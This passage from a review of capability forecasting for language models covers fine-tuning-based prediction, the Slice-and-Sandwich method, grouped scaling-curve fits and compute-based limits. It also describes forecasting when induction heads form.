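Fine-tuning can also reveal progress early. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) reports that weaker models fine-tuned on examples of a task leave the plateau at a lower level of general ability, and that more examples lower this level further. The researchers varied the amount of fine-tuning, fitted a curve to the shift, and extrapolated back to predict when a model given only a few examples in its prompt would leave the plateau. The method requires training examples for the task, and at least some of the available models must improve after fine-tuning.

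### Separating easy questions from hard ones

If gains on some questions cancel out losses on others, neither repeated sampling nor a finer test would help predict the jump. Wu and Lo found such opposing trends on multiple-choice tasks and use them in their forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich. It groups the questions by difficulty, fits a trend to each group using models below the jump, then extends and combines the trends to forecast performance on the whole task.

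Suppose three models of increasing size score 70, 62 and 58 percent on the easy questions and 20, 28 and 32 percent on an equal number of hard ones. The average stays at 45 percent, but the decline on the easy questions is slowing. If it reverses while scores on the hard questions keep improving, the average will rise.

Splitting the questions helps only if the forecaster fits a different type of curve to each group, and that choice depends on believing that performance on the easy questions will recover. In this example, fitting the same type of polynomial to both groups and averaging the results would give exactly the same flat forecast as fitting it to the total.

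Wu and Lo applied the method to MMLU, arithmetic and Persian question answering. They argue that earlier forecasting methods usually included models past the jump in the fit, which makes forecasting much easier. Their own fit uses only models below the jump, but they chose the dividing line by looking at the full curve. Someone forecasting an unknown jump wouldn't have that curve and couldn't be sure whether the newest model was just below the jump or far from it. The dividing line also affects how far ahead the method forecasts, since the test models are those beyond it.

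### Forecasts for larger and newer models

Xu and colleagues, from ByteDance, forecast a 70-billion-parameter model on eight benchmarks, including BIG-Bench Hard, with an average error of 1.55 percent. They had each of their smaller models answer every question 100 times and grouped questions whose success rates changed with size in similar ways. For each group, they fitted the following curve, where C is training compute, g is the score from guessing, and a, b and c are constants:

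score = g + (1 − g) × exp(−a × C^(−b) − c)

Including g lets the formula handle multiple-choice questions. Xu and colleagues then set aside the groups with no usable trend, including those on which the small models made no progress. They forecast performance on the remaining groups and used a smooth function to convert the forecast into a score for the whole benchmark.

The method therefore doesn't separately forecast performance on questions still on the plateau. It assumes that performance on them will keep a regular relationship with performance on easier questions of the same type. That seems reasonable for a broad benchmark, but it doesn't help with a task like modified arithmetic if performance on every question starts out flat. The low error is evidence that benchmark totals are predictable, but it doesn't show that abrupt jumps can be predicted.

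*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) extends the forecasts to current models. It uses results from about 7,000 model checkpoints, released between 2022 and 2026, on six benchmarks. For each amount of pretraining compute, it estimates a score that only the best models exceed. The researchers fitted these limits to earlier generations of models and tested them on later ones. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models within the limit differed from the intended share by less than 2 percentage points. In mathematics, the limit kept rising because newer models did better than older ones with the same compute. A developer can use such a limit to judge what a compute budget might achieve, but not to predict the size at which a particular model family's scores will jump.

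*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) instead predicts when induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence, will form during a single training run. The method uses an earlier change inside the network to forecast a range of times for each random seed. To measure false alarms, the researchers also trained models whose data or design they had altered so that induction heads could never form. The method passed a final test whose criteria they had fixed in advance.

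This kind of test could catch false forecasts like those from Ye and colleagues' predictor, which predicted jumps that did not happen. So far, researchers have used it only on small models and on abilities whose internal mechanism they already know. To use it on modified arithmetic or word unscrambling, they would first have to find an internal change that reliably comes before success on the task.
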